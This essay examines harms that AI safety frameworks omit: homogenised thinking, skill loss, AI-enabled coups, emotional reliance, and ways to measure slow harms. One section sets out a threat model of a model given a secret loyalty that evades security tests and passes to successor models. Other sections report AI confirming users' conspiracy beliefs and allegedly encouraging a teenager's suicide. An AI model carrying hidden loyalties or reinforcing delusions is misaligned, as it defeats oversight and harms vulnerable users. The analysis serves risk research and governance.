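The most important difference from electricity is that AI can replace the judgement people need to check it. Engineers can check a power supply by measuring the voltage themselves, but if AI makes an office's decisions, trains its new staff and reviews its mistakes, the office may have no independent way to find out that something is wrong. People can easily check some AI outputs, such as software with a machine-checked proof of correctness or a forecast of tomorrow's weather, and relying heavily on AI for these might be no worse than relying on a calculator. Dependence is more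 dangerous where the right answer takes a long time to emerge or is never known, as with many decisions about benefits, criminal sentences and medical treatment.

### What a test before release would miss

Testers can compare two models to see whether they make the same mistakes. But they cannot tell from a model's score on a caseworker's job how many caseworkers an office will keep, whether those caseworkers will practise working without the model, or which other organisations will buy it.

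Two departments of the same government depended on Anthropic's models to very different degrees. The health department turned Claude off in a day, though this made work somewhat harder for its scientists, while the Pentagon needed until October. The difference came from the systems that Palantir and the Pentagon had built around Claude, so no test Anthropic could have run on the model before release would have predicted it.

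## Does reliance on a few models narrow how people think?

AI models give more similar answers to open-ended questions than people do, and writers who take ideas from the same model produce more similar stories. People who get answers from AI while practising a skill tend to do worse right after, when they work without it. But there is no good evidence yet that using AI makes people think more alike when they work on their own, or that it has harmed a whole society in this way.

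The label "cognitive concentration" covers three claims: models give similar answers, people who use them become more alike, and people who delegate their thinking get worse at it. Either of the last two could be true without the other. A class could pick up phrases that one model often uses and still learn more than before, and people who each used a different model could all lose skills while their ideas stayed just as varied.

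### How similar the models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. The study gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Software converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and scored pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 for identical answers and about 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

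These scores are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original data, about 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

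Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. People might also choose a river very often, since the comparison is ancient. The researchers tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared the answers of 102 people and seven models from different companies on three creativity tests. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance was 0.74 between two people's answers and 0.46 between two models' answers. Across the three tests, the gap between people and models was 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The gap remained when the comparison was limited to one-word answers. Telling the models to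 be as original as possible raised the average distance between their answers only to 0.58. The study's main weakness is that the tests were short and artificial, and the models are now old.

Newer models don't seem to be more varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers collected one answer per model for each prompt and call their analysis preliminary.

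Models can also produce quite varied work when a task allows many approaches. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times on data that 73 human teams had already studied. Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models. The study covers only one research question, but it suggests that models that produce similar metaphors don't necessarily choose similar research methods.

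### Whether users become more alike

An early experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that getting ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but made the stories more similar to each other. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

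Access to five AI-generated ideas raised stories' ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which included whether the story could become a publishable book. The least creative writers gained most, so AI gave them ideas they probably wouldn't have had.

But the stories also became more alike. With one AI idea, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, which is about 11% of the 8.1-point range that the unaided stories covered. Liu and Shu (2026) measured the same stories with three other pieces of software in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and still found the effect, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations. The experiment's main weakness is that everyone used the same model for one very short task.

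AI can also make people's conclusions more alike. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among people who let AI write much of the text. Only 27 people used AI that heavily, and they chose to, so perhaps people without strong views were more willing to let AI write for them.

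A second part of the study avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had models from three companies revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and changed the essays in different directions. The models made larger changes that pushed the essays in the same direction, even when asked only to correct grammar. In practice, a writer could reject such changes.

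#### Words and ideas in the field

Outside experiments, the effect seems to depend on which choices people leave to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Many of these programs contain a "seed", a number that makes their random choices repeatable. Programmers generally regard the exact number as unimportant, and 42 was already popular as a joke from a comic novel. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the programs with a seed used the number 42. By May 2026, the share was 91.9%.

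The wording of the code also became more alike, especially in routine parts such as variable names, but Burtch found no such change in how contestants approached the problems. He thinks they tell the AI which method they want and leave the details to it. But contestants have a strong reason to differ, because copying a rival's approach rarely wins. An employee who only needs a program to work might leave the method to the model too. The study also relies mostly on timing, so other changes since 2022 may explain part of the trend.

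Ordinary writing shows a similar pattern. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the style more uniform and less complex but didn't change the core content.

Claims that whole online communities have converged since ChatGPT need particular care. In an earlier study, Liu found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu re-examined that study's six million comments and found that its similarity scores mostly reflected comment length. When they adjusted for length, the apparent effect of ChatGPT disappeared, as it did in 575,000 answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They also reviewed 31 studies of this kind, including the one by Patel and colleagues. Twelve compared different periods, and Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of them had adjusted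 its similarity scores for length.

All these studies examine finished texts or programs. A person who accepts a model's phrasing at work may still have quite different ideas outside work, and none of the studies tested for that.

### Whether people get worse at thinking

The study that attracted the most attention is also one of the weakest. In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG). According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without help. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

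Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that the study's design needed about 159 people. Only 18 returned for the session in which people switched between ChatGPT and working unaided, and some comparisons of essay topics used just two to four essays per group. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they corrected for so many, and they labelled connections as significant or highly significant instead of giving effect sizes. Weaker connectivity may only mean that people were paying less attention to an easier task, and people would be expected to remember less of a text they didn't write. The study therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT damages anyone's ability to think.

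Randomised experiments on learning provide better evidence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in total. In one, participants practised on 12 fraction problems, but only some had an AI assistant, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations, and they skipped more problems.

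That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who did badly during practice, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. With a fairer check and 585 people, the AI group scored 71% and the group without AI scored 77%, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they scored 65%. Those who had asked for hints scored 76%, almost the same as people without AI, though participants chose how to use it. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for a correct answer, so the experiments show an immediate drop in effort and performance, which may not last.

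Studies in schools and on learning platforms suggest that the harm can last longer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their practice results by 48%, but then scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues note that a version that guided students partly avoided this harm.

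*Faster Completion, Less Learning* also presents new data from a commercial maths platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily answer, and learned less from them. The study is very large, but no students were randomly assigned to use AI, so the conclusion depends on how well the researchers separated the problems AI can easily answer from the rest.

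Other results are more encouraging. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more in less time than classmates in an active-learning lesson. In a two-year trial, a tutor that coached students produced small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

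There is less evidence on critical thinking. In a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, people reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that this describes their experience and doesn't demonstrate a loss of skill. It is reasonable to conclude that people often learn less when they ask AI for answers while studying. It is still unknown whether years of use would make an educated adult reason less well.

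### From less variety to harm

Less variety isn't necessarily harmful. It harms no one that most programmers choose 42, and shared conventions can make code easier to read. People relied on shared sources such as national newspapers and standard textbooks long before AI, and a chatbot may offer some people a wider range of views than they had before.

**Correlated error.** People who check one another's work catch more errors when they think differently. Suppose five reviewers examine a medical trial that has a serious flaw. If each has a 20% chance of missing it and their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of the time. Now suppose all five instead accept the verdict of an AI model that misses such flaws 5% of the time. Each reviewer is more accurate than before, but they all miss the same flaws, so a flaw gets past all five 5% of the time.

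| Reviewers who rely on the model | Chance that the flaw gets past all five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032% |
| 1 | 0.008% |
| 2 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |

The first reviewer to adopt the model makes the flaw a quarter as likely to get through. Once all five have adopted it, the flaw is more than 150 times as likely to get through as it was without AI, even though each reviewer has become more accurate. The same problem arises in the example of two hospitals sharing a hiring algorithm. The mechanism is sound, but real reviewers would be less independent than these and some would question the model, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

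**Fewer independent checks.** Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis that found AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In their own comparison, AI-generated reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. Reviewers who use AI may be more lenient even without it, and the comparison doesn't show that the conference accepted worse papers. But if many reviewers use similar models, a bias in those models can affect a large share of decisions at once.

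Whoever sets a model's default behaviour may gain influence over its users. Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis about immigration. The share of its reports declaring the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. A supplier could build a similar instruction into a product without telling users, though nobody has shown that such instructions have changed the conclusions of a whole field. The experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued about basic income suggests that political opinions are fairly resistant to such influence. Defaults probably matter more for choices that people barely notice, like the seeds on Kaggle.

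A group whose members all pursue the same ideas may miss better ones. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hao and colleagues, who found that AI greatly increased individual scientists' output and citations but shrank the range of topics that scientists studied overall. This narrowing plausibly leads to fewer discoveries, but missed discoveries are hard to count.

### Why a model could still pass every test

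In the five-reviewer example, every row of the table uses the same model. A developer could test it thoroughly and correctly report that it misses fewer flaws than a human reviewer. But the danger depends on how many reviewers rely on the model and whether they also use anything else, and the developer can't learn these facts by examining the model.

The tests in current frameworks would not detect the problem either. A model could refuse to help with weapons, obey its users and give each of them a good answer, while giving millions of them much the same answer. Burtch makes a similar point about audits of AI-written code, which typically check whether each suggestion is correct and secure, but not what happens when many people adopt the same one. Users may not notice the effect themselves because, as *The convergence paradox* explains, monoculture describes a group, and the people within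 it can still feel distinctive.

A second model might not help the reviewers much. Wenger and Kenett's results suggest that switching to another company's model adds less variety than one might expect, at least for creative work. A textbook, an original source or a colleague who works without AI might add more.

A developer could still test part of this before a release. It could measure how closely its model's answers resemble those of competing models, or repeat the fraction experiment to see whether people do worse after a session with its model. These tests could at least identify a model that is unusually repetitive or too quick to give answers. The developer could also act on the results. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%, although the number of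 different ideas did not clearly increase.

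## Which other harms are left out, and who deals with them?

Frontier safety frameworks leave out most of the harms on the broadest lists of AI risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, job loss, emotional dependence on chatbots and the use of AI to seize power. Companies say that other policies and laws deal with these harms. That is mostly true of privacy, because European regulators can stop a product. For job loss and mental health, bodies outside the companies mostly act after people have been harmed. Nobody has a clear duty to prevent harm from many interacting AI agents, or harm to AI systems themselves.

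### How much of a longer list the companies cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier lists. It sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from toxic content to environmental harm.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many subdomains the company frameworks cover, so the figures here are rough. Between them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds that clearly match three: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and AI that pursues its own goals against human ones. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold matches part of a fourth, which combines disinformation, surveillance and mass influence. The total for these three companies is therefore four out of 24, or 17%. Other companies add fraud (Meta), child sexual exploitation (Cohere) and unlawful discrimination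 (NVIDIA and Cohere), which brings the total to seven, or 29%.

These percentages make the frameworks look narrower than they are, because the repository puts every kind of weapon and cyberattack into a single subdomain. Most lists of AI risks are also incomplete. In an earlier version of the repository with 23 subdomains, the average source list mentioned 34% of them and the most comprehensive mentioned 70%, according to MIT CSAIL. The clustering of the gaps is more informative than the percentages. The three leading companies have no threshold for any risk in five of the seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, people's relationships with AI, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

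*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, gives a second list of risks. This list is much closer to the companies' own view because it covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, and leaves eight risks. If Google's manipulation threshold counts, the three leading companies have thresholds for four of these: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and influence and manipulation. Even so, they have none for the other four: criminal use of AI-generated content, unreliable models, effects on jobs, and loss of human autonomy.

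### Whether the omitted harms are serious

To test whether many of the repository's 24 risks were minor, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate them over three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw each other's anonymous reasoning between rounds and could change their answers. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

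If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10%. Five stayed above 10% even if everyone took practical, cost-effective precautions. Frameworks are meant to address two of these five: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. None of the leading companies has a threshold for the other three, which are power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

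The definition of catastrophe weakens this result, because its financial threshold of $100 billion is about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. At that rate, a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the threshold. Job losses could therefore count as a catastrophe while being far milder than a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels of harm may not be equivalent, and that the percentages summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The study is good evidence that many specialists take the omitted harms seriously, but it can't show that they are as bad as a biological attack.

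Governments might cover the harms that companies leave out. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate more than 1,000 laws, standards and proposals on their coverage of the same subdomains. Privacy, security flaws, unreliable performance and lack of transparency were among the most covered. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems, risks from interacting agents, the devaluation of human work and culture, power centralisation, and environmental harm. The documents are mostly American, and many are only proposals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the model tended to rate a risk as covered whenever a document contained governance-related language. Even so, power centralisation stands out because experts doubt that ordinary precautions would contain it, governments rarely write about it, and the leading companies have no threshold for it.

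### Seizing power with AI

"Power centralisation" covers everything from a dominant company to a dictatorship. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed argument about the extreme case. A coup is deliberate and can be quick, unlike a gradual loss of influence.

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs many soldiers to occupy buildings and many officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do this work instead, which would let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

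They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader rather than the law. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that security tests fail to detect, and the model could act on it after the army had installed it in robots. If AI was doing most AI research, a secretly loyal model might pass the loyalty on to its successors. A few insiders could also have sole access to superhuman AI help in strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

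The argument depends on forecasts that could be wrong. AI would have to replace a large share of soldiers and officials, and armed forces usually adopt new equipment slowly. Courts, rival agencies and other AI companies might notice what was happening. They would be better able to resist if several developers had equally strong models, so the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead.

Frameworks address some of these routes better than others. They do very little about open loyalty to a leader, because a model that obeys its lawful commander hasn't malfunctioned or helped a criminal. Anthropic tried to rule out fully autonomous weapons through the terms of a contract, not through a framework threshold, and this led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

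Anthropic comes closest to addressing secret loyalties. It recommends that developers who reach its threshold for automated AI research make a strong argument that nobody has trained dangerous goals into their models, deliberately or by accident. It declared in November that it had met this threshold itself. It also plans to search its development logs for training data and processes that conflict with its published "constitution", which describes how its models should behave. These searches resemble the audits that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, although Anthropic's own staff and models would carry them out.

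A framework could make the problem of exclusive access worse. Anthropic recommends controls on insiders up to the chief executive, but a developer's usual response to a dangerous ability is to restrict who can use it. This keeps the ability away from terrorists, but it also widens the gap between what the developer's staff can use and what everyone else can. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties, so that no group has a monopoly. A developer could serve both aims by giving access to carefully vetted outsiders, but none of the leading companies limits how much more capable its internal models may be than the ones others can use.

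A coup could be sudden and very hard to reverse, so it would probably meet OpenAI's criterion on timing. Slowness therefore can't be the only reason that frameworks leave harms out. One obstacle to covering coups is that OpenAI measures severity in deaths, injuries and economic damage, and a bloodless coup might cause little such harm at first. Another is that the danger depends on who controls the model. Testers could check a model for a secret loyalty, but if it openly obeys a president, testing it would not reveal the president's intentions.

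### Emotional reliance and mental health

OpenAI has tested its models for some harms that are outside its Preparedness Framework. It already tested for suicide and self-harm when it announced in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean signs that someone is becoming attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

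The company estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Based on more than 800 million weekly users, Platformer calculated that the first group has about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each. Some people belong to more than one group.

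Such rare cases are hard to count. Suppose that 1,500 people in a million are unusually attached to ChatGPT, and that software detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else. It would flag 1,200 people correctly and 1,997 incorrectly, so most of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives and that its estimates may change considerably. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many of these people would have been unwell anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them.

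OpenAI tests what its models say in deliberately difficult conversations, and another language model grades the answers. OpenAI reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% for mental health between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. Clinicians found a smaller improvement when they compared the October version with the older GPT-4o. The newer model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers on emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with each other about 71% to 77% of the time.

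The results show that a developer can measure at least part of this harm before a release. But OpenAI created the two new tests for the October update, when the August model was already in use. The company also has not announced a score that would lead it to hold a model back. A model could pass the tests by gently encouraging a lonely user to see friends, even if the user kept talking to it for eight hours a day.

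Suicide might meet OpenAI's own criteria for a risk category. Death is irreversible, OpenAI staff already run relevant tests, and the company doesn't require all the deaths to occur in one incident. The main doubt is whether the harm is severe enough, because nobody has shown that ChatGPT contributes to thousands of deaths. That is a reasonable ground for leaving suicide out, but the evidence could change, and OpenAI holds much of it.

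So far, the strongest outside pressure has come from lawsuits. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes one brought in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months. More families sued later that year, alleging that ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards and had contributed to delusions and suicides. In its October announcement, OpenAI said it had trained the model to recognise distress better and guide people towards professional care.

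Lawsuits can make a company more careful with its next model. OpenAI announced its new tests two months after the Raines sued. In a later update, it described plans to simulate long mental health conversations and to let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused these changes. Even if it did, the courts became involved only after the Raines' child had died.

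### Who handles the other harms

| Harm | Who handles it | Instrument | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Governments and employers | Benefits, retraining, labour law | No |
| Discrimination | Courts and equality bodies; NVIDIA and Cohere for their own models | Anti-discrimination law, EU rules for high-risk systems, company reviews | Sometimes, for a particular product |
| Loss of privacy | Data protection authorities | Privacy law, such as the EU's GDPR | Yes, in the EU |
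| Environmental damage | Planning and environmental authorities | Permits, pollution limits, energy reporting | No, but it can stop a data centre |
| Many interacting agents | Nobody for the whole system; each developer or operator for its own agents | Voluntary testing; competition law for some collusion | Only if a developer chooses |
| Welfare of AI systems | A few developers | Voluntary research and assessments | Only if a developer chooses |

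#### Where the reply holds up

Privacy violations are the best example of a harm that regulators already deal with. Under the GDPR, a company must assess high-risk uses of personal data before starting them, and regulators can order it to stop. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks while the company made changes. A frontier safety framework would add little to this protection, although people in countries with weaker privacy laws have less of it.

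Leaving environmental damage out of the frameworks also makes sense, because by the time a company decides whether to release a model, it has already used the electricity for training. Officials who decide whether to permit a data centre or power station can act earlier. But each authority usually considers one site, while the total demand for energy comes from hundreds of sites in many countries.

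Discrimination law often applies to the tools built on an AI model rather than to the model itself. Bengio and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires fundamental rights assessments for high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring tools. However, thousands of tools may inherit the same bias from one underlying model. NVIDIA's framework is an exception among company policies because it includes unlawful discrimination at scale in a five-step risk score. At the highest score, an independent committee has to approve a detailed risk assessment.

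#### Where help comes afterwards

Unemployment benefits begin after someone has lost a job. This delay is less troubling than a late response to suicide, because money can replace lost wages and a worker can often find another job. Benefits work less well if AI takes over many occupations at once, or if the government loses the wage taxes that fund them.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that problems such as AI replacing human labour may need competition policy and labour protections as well as technical safeguards. That supports the companies' view that they can't solve the problem alone. But the experts in the study rated developers of general-purpose AI among the most responsible for addressing AI risks, alongside governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility partly by who can reduce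 a risk and partly by whose failure to act allows the harm. By that definition, a developer still has a duty to warn that a new model could replace a whole occupation, even though governments have a duty to support the unemployed.

Later remedies cannot undo some harms. Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks put less emphasis on sexual images made without the subject's consent. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, but other people may have copied them by then.

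#### Where nobody is clearly responsible

AI agents can interact in ways that no developer intended. Two shopping agents might learn to keep prices high, or one agent's mistake might spread through a chain of others that use its output. This could happen even if each agent had passed its own tests. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and real markets could contain millions of agents, so nobody can test every combination. A developer also has no right to test a rival's private system.

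Information about individual agents is scarce too. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers found agent-specific safety documents for only four of 30 leading agents. If two agents from different companies caused a crash together, each developer could blame the other, and both could blame the businesses that connected the agents. Financial regulators could investigate a crash on a stock exchange, but most places where agents interact have no equivalent supervisor.

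The welfare of AI systems is harder still, because nobody knows whether they can suffer. If they can, the only organisations now looking after their interests are the ones that own them and profit from their work. Anthropic published a welfare assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4, but no threshold in its framework depends on the result. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the scale of harms had no place for harm to an AI system, so the researchers asked experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several said their ratings mainly reflected uncertainty about how to do that, and the researchers left the result out of their main chart.

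## Can slow and diffuse harms be measured?

Researchers can already measure parts of these harms. They can test whether a model encourages people to think for themselves, estimate how often users hand over personal decisions, and track how AI changes hiring. But nobody has combined such measurements into good evidence about whether people as a whole are losing influence, and AI companies hold most of the data that could help.

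Weapons evaluations also rely on indirect evidence, so relying on it is not enough reason to leave slow harms out of a framework. Tracing a slow harm to one model is a bigger difficulty, and a company would need to do that before it could reasonably withhold the model.

### Why the usual tests don't work

A pre-release test measures what one model can do, so it works poorly for harms that many models and users cause together. Suppose a country's judges gradually lose the ability to check AI-written summaries of evidence. Some use Claude, some use Gemini, and others use a legal product whose maker has switched models twice. Each developer could truthfully say that the judges would have lost this ability even without its model.

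A fair comparison group is also hard to find. People who avoid AI differ from users in age, occupation and attitude, and AI can affect them anyway. A graduate who never uses a chatbot still applies to companies that hire fewer juniors because of AI. A study comparing this graduate with one who uses AI might find no difference, even though AI had hurt both.

Slow harms are also hard to measure because they take a long time to appear. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled trials of chatbot use that lasted between three and twelve weeks. In longer trials, more participants drop out. If 5% of the remaining participants left each month, only 29% would be left after two years, and they would probably be the ones who liked the product. The product would also have changed by then. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, three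 months after Opus 4.5.

Finally, a model's ability is a poor guide to how people will use it. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what customers do with Claude, provides some direct evidence of this. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how many decisions users left to the model, on a scale from 1 to 5. Conversations with the same model, Sonnet, scored 0.26 points higher in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than in its other apps, a difference that a test of Sonnet alone could not have predicted.

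### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes three layers of evaluation. Capability evaluation examines an AI system on its own, human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it, and systemic impact evaluation examines its effects on institutions, the economy and society. For misinformation, researchers might test how often a model states falsehoods, whether users believe them, and whether public trust in the news has changed.

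*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) explains that capability tests can give early signs of harm but are not sufficient evidence of it, and that some effects emerge only at scale. Since 2023, researchers have done a good deal of work on the first two layers and much less on the third.

### Testing the model: HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future" through action. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write messages from imaginary users and kept 500 for each of six behaviours. Another model, o3, graded the answers.

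| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
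| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Each answer starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a puzzling result, but not for a direct explanation. One model replied with a question, suggested a small experiment, and kept all 10 points. Another explained the result and scored zero because its faults added up to 18 points.

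Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. On important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's averaged 17.8%. Newer models were not reliably better. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. A developer could detect a drop like that before release and ask whether it was intended.

It is less clear that the drop was bad. Some adults want an AI companion, and an experienced user may prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question. When 468 people rated a sample of the answers, they often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, a typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The AI grader's agreement was higher, at 0.58, so the main problem is probably that people disagree about what supporting agency means.

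The tests are also in English, and each lasts a single exchange. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores. A model could raise one of them by asking questions all the time. Above all, the users are imaginary, so the results can't show that anyone's judgement got worse.

### Studying real conversations: *Who's in Charge?*

In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user: distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions and actions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the victim of an elaborate conspiracy. In others, it wrote all of a user's romantic messages,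 which the user seemed to send word for word.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as close even if the human chose "severe".

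Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software. Software made up roughly 40% of all use, so an average over all conversations understates how common the problem is in conversations on relationships and lifestyle.

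The researchers call this "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. They also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user ending a relationship because of a false belief, or regretting a message Claude had written. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%.

#### Has it become more common?

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

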